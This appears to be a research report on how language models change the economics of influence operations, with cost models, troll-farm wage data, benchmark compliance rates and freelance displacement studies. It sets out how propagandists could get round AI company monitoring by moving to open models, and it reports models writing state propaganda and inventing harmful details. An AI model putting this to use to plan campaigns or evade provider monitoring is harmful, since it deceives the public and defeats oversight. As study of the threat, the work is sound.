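# Which writing generative AI displaces first, and what that means for influence operations

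## The claim and how it can be tested

Large language models are programs that write text on request. They learn by predicting the next word across very large collections of human writing. By 2020, the best of them could produce several paragraphs that many readers could not tell from a person's, at very little cost per page. Many people therefore expected models to take over some paid writing. A common guess was that they would start with the cheapest text, which nobody is held accountable for, such as troll comments, spam, and filler articles on ad-funded sites, and would affect the work of reporters and analysts later.

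That guess has a consequence for influence operations, because they use a lot of short, unsigned, persuasive text. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines these operations as covert or deceptive efforts to influence the opinions of a target audience. The message can be true or false. The best-known example was run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff posed online as Black Americans and as conservative activists.

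In its strongest form the claim has two parts:

1. Models replace paid human writing earliest where the text is cheap and persuasive and nobody answers for it. The reason is the cost of checking. A newspaper that prints a false accusation can lose a lawsuit, so an editor has to go over whatever a model produces, and the editor's time eats up much of the saving. Someone who posts two hundred comments under invented names can skip most of that.
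2. Influence operations buy such text in bulk, so they should be among the early adopters, and they should get more propaganda for the same money.

The second part assumes that writing makes up a large share of what an operation spends, which the first part does not establish. If most of the money goes to getting accounts and audiences, the first part could be true and disinformation would still cost nearly as much as before.

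### Skill, length and accountability

A troll's comment under a news story is short, takes little training to write, and has no consequences for its author if it is wrong. An unsigned filler article about saving money on car insurance is much longer but takes hardly more skill to write, and nobody is held responsible for its errors either. A signed investigation of a minister's finances is long, takes months of reporting, and can end the reporter's career if it is wrong.

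The comment and the investigation differ in skill, length and accountability, so if models write many comments and few investigations, that alone does not show which difference is responsible. Texts that are short but accountable, or long but unaccountable, are more useful for testing this. The dosage line on a medicine packet is short, but someone is accountable for every character of it. The Inside Syria Media Center, a news website that was a front for Russian military intelligence, ran long articles by invented journalists, and sympathetic publications reprinted some of them without knowing their origin. Long-form propaganda takes time and expertise, as Goldstein and colleagues point out, but an invented journalist cannot be held accountable for it. If accountability determines which writing models take over first, they should take over the invented journalists' articles early and the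 dosage lines late, whereas if length determines it, the order should be the reverse.

Writing troll comments also takes some skill. Posing as a local means getting the slang right, and investigators have caught fake accounts that misused an idiom or typed a backtick where a native speaker would use an apostrophe. A fluent model gives an operation a skill it may not have been able to hire.

An influence operation does not answer for errors of fact, but it can lose its accounts if someone discovers it. The Inside Syria Media Center collapsed after its invented journalists began to plagiarise one another and an editor at another publication asked about it. Goldstein and colleagues think bots that post an occasional incoherent tweet might be good enough for causing chaos around a topic, provided the errors do not help anyone detect or trace the accounts. Low-accountability text is therefore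 text in which most errors have little consequence for the operator, though errors that expose the operator can still be serious.

### Displacement, assistance, added volume and replaced copying

When machine-written text turns up somewhere, at least four different things may have happened.

- Displacement: a model does work that somebody used to do for pay. Operators linked to the Internet Research Agency once hired freelance journalists, who did not know whom they were working for, to write for front publications. If a model now writes those articles, the freelancers have lost the work.
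- Assistance: the writer stays and works faster or better. Goldstein and colleagues imagined operators using a model as an "autocorrect for cultural context" when they write for a country they do not know well.
- Added volume: the text would not have existed otherwise. In 2022 a researcher trained a model on posts from the message board 4chan and then put more than 30,000 of its outputs on the board. No one would have paid a person to write them.
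- Replaced copying: the operator used to paste the same text everywhere and now has a model vary it. The text changes, but no writer loses anything.

AI's replacement of copying matters a good deal for propaganda because copying was the usual shortcut. Between 2014 and 2016, political operatives often ran networks of automated accounts to push hashtags, and the networks could be detected because their posts used identical wording, which researchers call copypasta. Twitter then changed how it ranked trending topics, and some well-resourced state propagandists moved to fewer, better-developed fake personas. A model makes large networks practical again by wording each post differently. Similarly, DCWeekly, a Russian-linked propaganda site, went from copying other outlets' articles to having a model rewrite them. In both settings, an operation can adopt AI very early while displacing almost nobody,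 so the two parts of the claim need separate tests.

### What an influence operation does

Writing is one step among several in an influence operation. *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns*, a 2021 framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the work into stages. According to a summary by the Information Professionals Association, operators begin with reconnaissance, studying the audience and picking the divisions and themes they can use. They then build infrastructure, meaning believable personas, social media accounts and groups. Next they create content, from one-line posts to long articles, memes and videos. They deploy it, and amplify it with bots, with the platforms' ranking algorithms and by tricking real people into passing it on. Finally, they keep engaging the people they have reached. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis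 of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) offers investigators another phase-by-phase model, meant to help them detect and disrupt operations sooner.

Most researchers place language models at the content stage of influence operations. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of how readily models assist state-run operations, is based on the expectation that operators will want models to write social media posts, news articles and comments. Even if a model writes comments for free, the operator still needs accounts to post them from and people to read them.

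In 2020 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *The Breakout Scale* by Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations. The scale assesses whether anyone noticed an operation by placing it in one of six categories according to how far it has spread, using only evidence that outsiders can observe and check.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
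| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat it |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people repeat it |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

More text does not by itself move an operation up the scale. An operation that adds a thousand comments read by only one Facebook group stays in Category 1, and reaching Category 4 depends on journalists. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns seeking virality but misses those that build relationships inside a community and don't aim for wide exposure. A low category is therefore weak evidence that such a campaign failed. These campaigns may also gain the most from a model that can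 hold many conversations at once.

### Where the expectation came from

The expectation is about as old as the first models that could write a coherent paragraph. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 in *Better language models*, which listed four possible malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. The company held back the largest version for nine months. By the end of that period, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, had monitored forums used by people interested in such misuse. They saw some discussion of using GPT-2 for "high-volume/low-yield operations like spam and phishing", but no sign of anyone writing the code. They also warned that state-backed groups are much harder to observe, so the lack of activity on the forums showed little about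 the operators who mattered most.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, gives a reason to expect misuse that fits poorly with the idea that AI displaces worthless text first. According to the paper, many harmful activities were short of people who could write *well enough*, so better models would help by raising quality. It also describes a disinformation bot whose output makes sense 99% of the time. The bot saves labour, but someone still has to filter out the nonsense, which limits how far the operation can grow. Professional threat analysts told the researchers that they had seen no discernible change in operations since GPT-2.

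*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises an October 2020 workshop on GPT-3. One participant suspected that human labour might remain the more cost-effective way to produce disinformation. Others thought automation would be more cost-effective, and they agreed that somebody should measure it. The summary also left open whether to worry more about profit-seekers producing low-grade spam or about states producing persuasive text. DiResta's *In the Future, Propaganda Will Be Computer-Generated* (2020), published a month before the workshop, made no such distinction and described GPT-3 as writing long articles as effortlessly as tweets.

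In May 2021, CSET researchers ran the first systematic trial, giving GPT-3 six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* reports that the model did best on the simplest task, excelling at writing varied short messages on a set theme with little human involvement. It did reasonably well at rewriting a news article to shift its slant, though the researchers cautioned that they had tested this only on a small scale. For messages aimed at particular groups or meant to change minds, they had a person work with the model. They judged that GPT-3's faults, such as losing focus and drifting towards extreme views, mattered less in disinformation than elsewhere, which is close to the accountability argument. But they did not expect the model to replace all the humans, and Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quoted their view that no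 existing autonomous system could replace the whole Internet Research Agency.

The fullest forecast, published in January 2023, came out of an October 2021 workshop of 30 specialists. Goldstein and colleagues expected cheaper text to draw in new propagandists, favour influence-for-hire firms, and make campaigns harder to discover because they would no longer repeat the same copied text. Their short cost formula showed that a model saves money if a person can review its outputs sufficiently faster than they can write posts. They were highly confident that models would be useful to propagandists but much less confident about how. One question they left open was when easy-to-use tools would reach people with no technical training.

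In 2022 the leading models could write about 1,500 words at a time and struggled to stay coherent over long passages, which was a good reason to expect AI to displace tweets before articles. Current models do not have that problem, so arguments from length have lost most of their force. The argument from accountability depends less on how good the models are.

### Rival views

The main alternative is that the bottleneck is distribution. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make this case in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023. They accept that generative AI makes disinformation much cheaper to create, but argue that getting it into people's feeds costs far more and that generative AI does nothing to reduce that cost. If so, operations may well adopt models early, simply because they are available, and gain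 little from them.

Displacement could instead begin in the middle of the market, with competent commercial writing, and reach the bottom later. Troll comments are cheap because the people who write them earn little, so automating each one saves little. A company that replaces an expensive copywriter saves more per page, even after paying someone to check the result. The GPT-3 paper implies another possibility, that operators will value models mostly for text they could not produce before, such as fluent posts in a foreign language or long articles that pass for journalism.

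### What would count as evidence

No single kind of study covers the whole claim. Cost models show when using a language model would save money, given a wage and a usable rate (the share of outputs an operator can post after at most a light edit), but they do not show that anyone has switched. Studies of freelance platforms and payrolls come closest to observing displacement. Many use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in exposed jobs with the change in unexposed jobs over the same months. These studies provide little evidence about troll farms, which seldom appear in platform or payroll records.

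AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text, can show where such text is common, but they cannot distinguish displacement from the other three cases. They also make errors, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* noted in 2019 that a detector would need very few false positives to be practical. Investigations of single sites can do better because a site's archive may show what the operator published before switching to AI. However, the operators whom investigators catch are probably more careless than the rest.

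Disclosures by AI companies and platforms show most directly what operators ask models to do. But they cover only the campaigns somebody found, and Goldstein and colleagues treat the public record as a likely undercount. AI companies can't see what operators do with models run on their own hardware. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) concludes from tests of English replies of about 300 characters that fully automated operations of this kind are already feasible. Such experiments show what is possible, and persuasion experiments show how a text affects people who have agreed to read it. Budgets and price lists for accounts are more informative about whether a real audience would ever see the text.

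Effects are the hardest to establish. Clicks and shares are poor measures of influence. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) instead requires a change in behaviour, compared with what would probably have happened without the operation. That comparison is possible for very few campaigns.

Several findings would count against the claim:

- Paid work in skilled or accountable writing falls as early, and by as much, as work in low-accountability text.
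- Machine-written text is as common in signed and edited genres as in anonymous ones of similar length.
- Influence operations use models mainly to reword copied material or to add posts nobody would have bought. This would leave early adoption standing and remove the displacement.
- Operators turn to models chiefly for long articles, translation or tasks other than writing, with comments a minor use.
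- Writing proves to be a small part of what operations pay for, or campaigns that adopt models reach no further than comparable ones that do not. The forecast of much cheaper disinformation would then fail, even if models had taken over every troll comment.

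## Cost models of automated propaganda

The claim that language models will take over the writing of troll comments before other kinds of writing depends on the cost of checking the models' output. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates this cost for a propaganda outlet that already has staff and accounts and is deciding whether to adopt a language model.

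### Writing compared with reviewing

If a writer earns w dollars an hour and produces L posts an hour, each post costs w/L dollars. At $3 an hour and 20 comments an hour, each comment costs 15 cents.

With a language model, the same person prompts it, reads what it produces and decides what to post, perhaps after a light edit. The cost then depends on three more quantities:

- α is how many times faster the person can prompt and review an output than write a post.
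- IC is the computing cost of one output.
- p is the usable rate.

The reviewer gets through αL outputs an hour, so each output costs w/(αL) in wages plus IC in computing. Only a share p of them can go online, which means the operator pays for 1/p outputs to get one post:

Cost of a usable post = (w/(αL) + IC) / p

Computing usually costs very little compared with wages. If we ignore it, generating and reviewing text costs less than writing it by hand (w/L) when α > 1/p, where α is the share of outputs that are usable and p is how many times faster reviewing is than writing. The wage w and the writing speed L cancel out. For example, if a reviewer works five times faster than a writer, the operator saves money as long as more than one output in five is usable.

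Without computing costs, the same cancellation means that a post made with the model costs 1/(αp) of what it cost before. The wage and the length of the text therefore affect the dollars saved but not the percentage saved, unless length changes α or p.

### What troll writers earn

Musser takes wage and quota figures from press reports on Russian operations. The Internet Research Agency advertised jobs in 2014 and 2015 at 40,000 rubles a month, which Musser converts to between $2.86 and $9.53 an hour in 2022 dollars. The range is wide mostly because the ruble collapsed in late 2014. In 2022 a reporter for the St Petersburg outlet *Fontanka* applied to Cyber Front Z, which appears to have links to the agency, and got an offer worth $1.41 to $2.78 an hour. Cyber Front Z asked for 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour. The agency had asked staff who ran Twitter accounts for only about five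 or six tweets an hour.

The speed-up α is the weakest input, because nobody had measured it for propaganda. Musser based it on data about programmers who use AI to complete their code. In one Google study, programmers accepted a quarter of the suggestions and worked 6% faster overall, which implies an α of about 4.3. Musser let α range from 2 to 10 and the computing cost from 0.06 to 2.4 cents a post, assuming 40 tokens (the word fragments in which providers bill) per post.

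Musser then drew 10,000 random combinations from these ranges. A handwritten post cost 44 cents on average, ranging from 6 cents to $1.91. The language model became cheaper at a usable rate of about 0.25, with a 95% range of 0.12 to 0.51, and almost all of that uncertainty came from α. At a usable rate of 0.75, an operator would save a little over $3 million on ten million posts, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

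The $3 million savings figure is too high for the cheapest kind of text. Musser sampled wages and quotas separately, so many combinations pair one operation's pay with another's workload. At Cyber Front Z's own pay and quota, a comment costs 6 to 14 cents. Writing ten million of them by hand would cost roughly $0.6 million to $1.4 million, so a language model could not save $3 million. The large savings come from slower, better-paid work, such as running a Twitter persona at five posts an hour.

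Ten million posts is a realistic volume for a few states. Musser estimates 17 million tweets each for Serbia and Saudi Arabia and 15 million for Turkey, based on the size of the data files Twitter released on state-linked campaigns between 2018 and 2021. But many of the Saudi and Egyptian tweets were Quran quotations posted automatically, so a language model would not save any wages on them.

### Three worked examples

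The numbers in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how the formula behaves. They leave out computing costs.

| Text | Pay and time | α | p | Written by a person | Drafted by a model and reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troll comment | $3 an hour, 20 an hour | 5 | 0.75 | $0.15 | about $0.04 |
| Signed article, fully checked | $40 an hour, 8 hours | 1.5 | 0.5 | $320 | about $427 |
| Same article, unsigned and unchecked | $40 an hour, 8 hours | 10 | 0.9 | $320 | about $36 |

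The two articles have the same length and the same wage, but the publisher is accountable for the signed one and so has to check it more thoroughly before printing. Someone has to trace every name, figure and quotation in the signed draft, which takes five hours and twenty minutes, and half the drafts need more than a light edit. For the unsigned article, someone skims the draft for 48 minutes and rejects one in ten. Using the model raises the cost of the signed article by a third and cuts the cost of the unsigned one by almost nine-tenths.

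The assumptions behind both article figures favour that conclusion, though. The formula treats a draft that needs more than a light edit as a total loss, but an editor would normally repair it. With an α of 1.5, the model breaks even at a usable rate of 0.67, so moderately better drafts would turn the loss into a gain. The figure for the unsigned article overstates the saving, because a publisher who doesn't care about errors would not have paid for eight hours of careful work. If a person could write the unchecked version in two hours, it would cost $80, and the model would save $44 rather than $284.

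The examples also show why the middle of the market might automate first. Automating a comment cuts its cost by 73%, which saves only 11 cents. At the table's prices, an operator would have to automate about 2,600 comments to save as much as by automating one unsigned article. Ten full-time troll writers at $3 an hour cost about $4,800 a month, while ten copywriters at $40 an hour cost about $64,000. If switching to AI takes the same effort in both offices, the copywriters' employer has much more reason to do it.

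### Monitoring by AI companies

A company that sells access to its model can monitor what customers ask for and close the accounts of propagandists. Musser assumes that each output has a probability λ of being detected and that each detection costs the propagandist P. P is the cost of the time a worker needs to get around the ban, which Musser estimates at half an hour to two hours, or $6.84 on average. Monitoring therefore adds Pλ to the expected cost of each output.

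If the operator's only other option is human writers, a detection rate below 0.1% per output makes little difference, and a rate of 1% adds about 7 cents to the cost of each output. For a model with a usable rate of 0.75, the company would have to catch about 4% of outputs (95% range: 0.9% to 12%) before human writers became cheaper. At 4%, an account would last 25 outputs on average.

Now suppose the operator can also download an open model and run it privately, where no company can see the prompts. Let p₁ be the usable rate of the monitored model and p₂ that of the open one. If the two cost the same to run, the operator stays with the monitored model only while

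Pλ < (w/(αL) + IC) × (p₁ − p₂)/p₂

The right-hand side is the cost of reviewing one output multiplied by the monitored model's advantage, which is about 11% if the open model's usable rate is 90% of the monitored one's. Reviewing an output costs about 10 cents at Musser's average inputs, so the operator will tolerate an expected cost from monitoring of about one cent per output. A detection rate of around 0.2% is enough to make the operator switch to the open model rather than return to human writers. Musser estimates that the switch costs the operator less than $250,000 over ten million posts, a small part of the $3 million saving. If the open model is as good as the monitored one, monitoring costs the operator nothing.

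The paper's sensitivity analysis gives a maximum of $740,000 for usable rates of 0.75 and 0.70, which looks too high, since the formula yields only about $100,000 for that pair at average inputs. The lower figure would strengthen Musser's conclusion. CSET's *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists?*, Musser's summary for policymakers, suggests that a detection rate of roughly 1% per output may be enough to make operators switch to open models.

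Small campaigns may stay with monitored models. If adapting an open model costs $600 and the monitored model's provider detects 0.1% of outputs, switching to the open model saves money only above about 130,000 outputs. Training a model from scratch for $4.6 million would save money only above 410 million. Musser cites an estimate that the Chinese government posts 448 million comments a year, but many separate officials write them, and none of them would recover the training cost alone.

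At least one large campaign appears to have used open models. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard et al., 2026) analysed 2,646 French articles from the Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 or CopyCop. Its tests support an earlier attribution to Llama 3, a family of models that anyone can download, and suggest that the operators also used Mistral models. This fits Musser's prediction, although the operators may have chosen these models for other reasons, such as secrecy.

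### Prices and computing needs in 2026

The most expensive model Musser considered, GPT-4, cost $60 per million output tokens. In autumn 2026 OpenAI charges 50 cents per million for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest flagship model, and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, its most expensive. A 40-token comment from Luna costs 0.002 cents, and a thousand tokens of instructions add 0.01 cents. Competition has helped bring prices down. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI cut the price of the previous Luna by 80% in July, when cheaper Chinese open models were putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic.

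Even entirely free computing would have a limited effect on Musser's estimates, because most of the money already goes to the reviewer. The average break-even point would fall from a usable rate of about 0.25 to about 0.20, and the saving on ten million posts would rise from about $3.1 million to $3.2 million.

Small groups can also run a model privately. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, estimated the computing needed to repeat the "Brexit botnet", in which 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 tweets in two weeks. Puri simulated 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each, written over 15 to 30 days by models with at most 30 billion parameters. Consumer hardware could largely handle this. Ten V100 chips, an older data-centre processor, provided more computing power than the upper estimate for every campaign in the study, including voice-cloning fraud and faked images.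 Puri had already raised the upper estimates tenfold to cover tasks the simulation left out. Ten such chips cost a few thousand dollars second-hand.

Renting a model is cheaper still. The largest version of that campaign requires ten million output tokens. At the 28 cents per million that DeepSeek charged for its V4 Flash model in summer 2026, the writing would cost $2.80, plus a little for the prompts. Puri cautions that nobody has fully proved models this small write well enough for such a campaign.

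### How many outputs are usable

The usable rate affects the saving much more than computing prices do, but it is harder to measure. *InfoOps Bench* provides a rough proxy. In July 2026, it tested 17 models by asking them to write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources, and counted how often the post kept the claim intact or made it more harmful. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did this 9% of the time and Mistral's Ministral 14B 91% of the time. Thirteen models were above 44%, well past Musser's break-even point. Only the three Anthropic models were clearly below it, mostly because they refused or objected, not because they wrote badly. An operator can choose the model that complies most often, so the highest rates are the relevant ones.

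*AI Propaganda factories with language models* found no refusals in 11,520 replies from four small models, which were given only a short description of the persona. When the models answered an original post, though, only 3% to 25% of their replies, depending on the model, came within a fifth of the requested length. Missing the length would be a serious fault in an advertisement with a fixed space, but it hardly matters in a comment thread.

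The same experiment also used a language model to review the outputs, which changes the economics more than any price cut because it removes wages from the formula. The troll comment in the example then costs a small fraction of a cent instead of 4 cents. The experiment shows that such a system runs, but not that its filter works well, since no person checked the scores and the judge was the same Qwen model as one of the four writers. A poor filter may be enough for some campaigns. Musser thinks full automation could already work where the aim is to distract people and the quality of each post does not matter. Full automation carries some risk of exposure, though. In April 2023, networks of Twitter accounts were posting ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently because nobody had checked the text first.

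### If models can check facts

If the usable rate rises to almost 1 for every kind of text, a post costs about 1/α of what it would without the model, and only reading time is left to cut. The cost of a troll comment made with the model falls from 4 cents to 3. The cost of a signed article falls from $427 to $213, a third less than the original $320. The model still saves a larger share on comments, at 80%, but it now lowers the cost of accountable writing too.

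The rest of the gap depends on whether editors can rely on a machine to check claims. OpenAI charges $10 per thousand web searches, so two searches for each of 100 claims in an article would cost $2, plus the cost of the tokens the model reads. If machine checking lets an editor finish in two hours (α = 4) and 95% of drafts are usable, the article costs about $86, a saving of 73%, the same percentage as for the comment in the table. The cost of checking would then give no reason for comments to be displaced first, and each article would save $234, compared with 11 cents for each comment.

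Some models already question false claims without being told to. In *InfoOps Bench*, Claude Opus 5 flagged 81% of the claims as false or doubtful without web access, while Ministral 8B flagged 3%. Before the test, a model with web search also labelled the claims. But these are public claims that other outlets may have covered. A web search cannot confirm what a minister's accountant said on the phone, and that kind of checking takes much of the time in investigative work.

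A model that objects to dubious claims also helps a newspaper but lowers the usable rate, p, for a propagandist, who has to discard the output if it disputes a claim meant to be repeated. The three Ministral models made the claim more harmful in 62% to 67% of their responses, for instance by inventing details. Many of those posts would suit a troll farm, but no newspaper could print them. The usable rate therefore depends on both the model and the publisher, which a single figure for "model quality" would hide.

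Musser's formula omits the damage a published error does to the publisher. If a share q of published texts contain a serious error, and each such error costs D, errors add qD to the expected cost of each text. For a troll comment, D is close to zero unless the error exposes the operation. If a newspaper loses $50,000 over a false accusation, and one article in a thousand contains one, that adds $50 to the expected cost of each article. Human reporters make serious errors too, so the comparison depends on whether they or the model have the lower q. If a model with good checking tools made fewer serious errors than a reporter and an editor, accountability would become a reason to use it.

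### What the formula leaves out

Musser's formula compares costs, but propagandists may not be trying to minimise them. A firm that sells influence campaigns keeps whatever it saves on writers, while a government department whose standing depends on its headcount may prefer to keep them. Musser also points out that deepfakes remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed, which suggests that ease of use matters more to propagandists than technical capability. The formula also ignores gains in quality, which could lead an operation to adopt a model that saves it no money.

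The largest omission is the cost of everything other than writing. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than producing the content. In Olejnik, Dong and colleagues' *IO Factory* (2026), a simulator of influence campaigns, content production is one of ten phases. *Puppets or partners?* (2026), which examines campaigns that give AI-written messages to real people to post, puts the cost of generating the messages close to zero once the system exists, but predicts that recruitment would make such a campaign more expensive than a fully automated bot farm. If writing made up a tenth of an operation's budget, cutting the cost of writing by 70% would reduce the total by 7%.

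## Freelance and payroll studies of writing work

Musser's formula shows when a model would save an employer money. Economists have studied whether employers then stopped paying writers, mostly by looking at online freelance platforms such as Upwork, where clients hire people for single jobs. A change in demand appears there within weeks, because a client who no longer needs a writer posts no job, while a company with staff writers would have to lay someone off or wait for someone to leave.

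The platform studies compare the periods before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They use difference-in-differences, which measures the change against the change in work that ChatGPT affected less. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) and *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) count job posts. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) and *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) follow individual freelancers on Upwork.

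| Study | Records | Comparison group | Relative change after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues | 1.2 million job posts, July 2021 to July 2023 | Data entry, audio and video jobs | Writing posts down 30% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Over 3 million job posts, January 2021 to September 2023 | 45 groups of skills that ChatGPT helped with little | Posts for replaceable skills down 24% |
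| Hui and colleagues | 79,322 freelancers, January 2022 to April 2023 | Freelancers in less affected occupations | Writers' monthly jobs down 2%, earnings down 5.2% |
| Siddiq and Zhang | 49,610 freelancers with 2.26 million contracts, January 2021 to March 2026 | Job categories with no exposure to language models | Contracts in the most exposed category down 7.0%, and 9.6% in the last year |

### How much writing work disappeared

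The 30% figure comes from subtracting the average fall in three other kinds of work from the fall in writing. Demirci and colleagues took the logarithm of the number of posts in each country each week and averaged it before and after ChatGPT. For writing, which includes ghostwriting, editing and proofreading, the average fell by 0.49. It fell by 0.24 for data entry and by 0.07 each for audio and video work, averaging about 0.13 across the three. The difference is 0.36, which corresponds to a 30% fall in writing posts relative to the other work.

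The 30% estimate depends on the comparison group. The same averages show demand for writing falling about 22% relative to data entry alone, and about 34% relative to audio or video alone. If AI also reduced demand for data entry, the 30% estimate is too low.

Posts for writing jobs fell further than those for software development (21%) or engineering (10%), which a general slump on the platform would not explain. Demirci and colleagues also checked how often people searched Google for ChatGPT together with each kind of work. Posts fell more where those searches rose more, which makes ChatGPT a more likely cause.

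Teutloff and colleagues sorted posts into 116 clusters by the skills employers listed. They labelled 12 clusters "substitutable", meaning a non-expert using the ChatGPT of November 2022 could do the work about as well as a freelancer. Most of these involved writing or translation. In another 59 clusters, the work still needed an expert, but a model could at least halve the time it took. The other 45 formed the comparison group. The researchers and GPT-4o assigned the labels in 2024, when people already knew that demand for writers had fallen, so hindsight may have made the groups fit the outcome too well.

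Much of the 24% gap comes from growth in the comparison group, where posts rose by 17%. The paper reports that posts for substitutable skills fell by 7%, but that figure comes from subtracting 24 from 17. Multiplying 1.17 by 0.76 instead gives 0.89, a fall of about 11%, so writers and translators lost roughly a tenth of their posts.

The studies of individual freelancers report much smaller losses, partly because of how they measure change. The freelancers in Hui and colleagues' study started a job only once every two or three months on average, and the researchers transformed the job counts in a way that compresses changes at such low numbers. The chance that a writer got any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, which Hui and colleagues put at about 10% of the starting level. Siddiq and Zhang's measure has a similar effect, so their 7% drop would mean losing about one contract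 in ten for someone who used to get exactly one every quarter.

Both teams also collected the profiles afterwards, in April 2023 and March 2026, so they missed writers who had already closed their accounts. Siddiq and Zhang's comparison group may also have lost work to AI. Their exposure scores count only what a language model could do by itself, so graphic design scores zero and most software development scores near zero, but image generators and coding agents have since changed both fields. Demirci and colleagues had already found an 18% fall in graphic design posts by 2023. If AI has reduced work in the comparison group too, the 9.6% loss for the most exposed category is an underestimate.

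### Which texts clients stopped buying

In Teutloff and colleagues' data, job posts for company "About Us" pages fell the most, by 59% relative to the comparison group. Posts for property descriptions and other real-estate copy fell 52%, those for translation between Western European languages 23%, and those for blog content, the largest writing cluster, 20%. Posts for fiction, editing and explainer-video scripts did not fall significantly. Teutloff and colleagues warn that the estimates for single clusters are uncertain and advise readers to focus on the largest rises and falls.

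This order does not fit the simplest version of the accountability argument. A company publishes its "About Us" page under its own name, and a false claim there could embarrass it. It risks less with an unsigned blog post written to attract search traffic, but demand for blog posts fell much less than demand for "About Us" pages.

The time a client needs to check a text fits the findings better. A business owner knows when the company was founded and what it sells, and can check a page about it in a minute or two. An estate agent has the number of bedrooms on file. In Musser's terms, α is high for these texts because the client can review them much faster than a freelancer can write them. A blog post on an unfamiliar subject takes the client longer to check. A client with a machine-written draft may still want to pay for editing, since editing is a form of checking. None of the studies tested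 this explanation directly, and the blog cluster must contain everything from filler to expert articles.

Low accountability is therefore only one reason a text might take little effort to check. A troll farm can check less because most errors do not matter to it, while a bakery owner can spot the errors quickly. Both should find models attractive, but these data include only the bakery's work.

The budgets give some support to the view that displacement begins in the middle of the market. Among jobs with a stated budget, Teutloff and colleagues' estimates imply that substitutable jobs averaged about $380 before ChatGPT, compared with about $630 for jobs in the comparison group. An employer who saves most of $380 saves far more than the 11 cents on a troll comment. But the cheapest persuasive text is largely absent from these platforms, so the data cannot show whether AI displaced it earlier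 or later.

Most of the losses were in short jobs. Posts for substitutable work of up to three weeks fell by 25%. For longer jobs, the estimated declines range from 6% to 13%, and none is statistically distinguishable from zero. The finding does not show that models replaced short texts first, because it measures the length of contracts, not texts. A three-week job might be a catalogue of 500 products, while a year-long one might be a weekly newsletter of 300 words. A writer on a long contract may also do things that a single prompt cannot, such as learning what the client's customers complain about.

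Tools such as Google Translate had already affected translation work before ChatGPT, so Demirci and colleagues left it out of their analysis. In the later data, demand for translation fell more for Western European languages than for Arabic or Hebrew. Teutloff and colleagues link this to the models' weaker performance in less common languages at the time.

These figures for particular kinds of text all end in 2023, so they describe how clients reacted to the earliest versions of ChatGPT. Models have improved a lot since then, and fiction or video scripts may no longer be safe from displacement. Siddiq and Zhang's data continue to March 2026 but cannot show the order in which AI displaces different kinds of writing, because their method gives articles, advertising copy, academic writing and grant proposals the same exposure score of 0.615.

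### Whether less skilled writers lose first

Hui and colleagues found no evidence that experience or skill protected freelancers from losing work, as it should have if models displaced the least skilled writers first. They checked six measures: past jobs, past earnings, the skill level that earlier employers had asked for, Upwork's "Top Rated" badge, success rate and hourly rate. In several cases the better freelancers seemed to lose more, although many of those estimates were too imprecise to rely on. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, the researchers' summary for policymakers, is firmer and describes the losses as especially pronounced among experienced, higher-priced freelancers.

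Job posts also show no sign that novices lost more work than experienced freelancers. Employers on the platform that Teutloff and colleagues studied state whether they want a novice, an intermediate freelancer or a veteran. For substitutable skills, posts seeking novices fell by 17%, those seeking intermediates by 24% and those seeking veterans by 26%. The differences are within the margin of error, and the labels describe whom the employer wanted rather than who got the job.

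Clients decide one job at a time, so the kind of text can predict a writer's losses even when the writer's rank does not. Suppose a beginner and a veteran each write five "About Us" pages and edit five reports a year. If demand for the pages falls by 59% and demand for editing stays the same, both writers lose about three of their ten jobs. If the veteran charges $80 a page and the beginner $20, the veteran loses four times as much money. Experience would protect the veteran only if it had led to different work or if clients still saw a reason to pay more for the same page.

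Clients may now see less reason to pay more for the best freelancers. In experiments, AI tools have tended to help weaker workers more than stronger ones, which narrows the difference in what a client receives. Hui and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for their results. Another is that the best freelancers kept charging high prices after a cheap substitute appeared. They may also have been doing jobs that were easier to automate, in which case the kind of work would again explain the loss.

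Siddiq and Zhang tested whether clients now treat freelancers as more interchangeable, a change economists call the commoditisation of labour. For each quarter, they built a statistical model that uses the self-description, credentials, platform reputation and hourly rate on a freelancer's profile to predict how much work that freelancer gets. They then tried these four parts of the profile in every possible combination and averaged how much each part changed the prediction.

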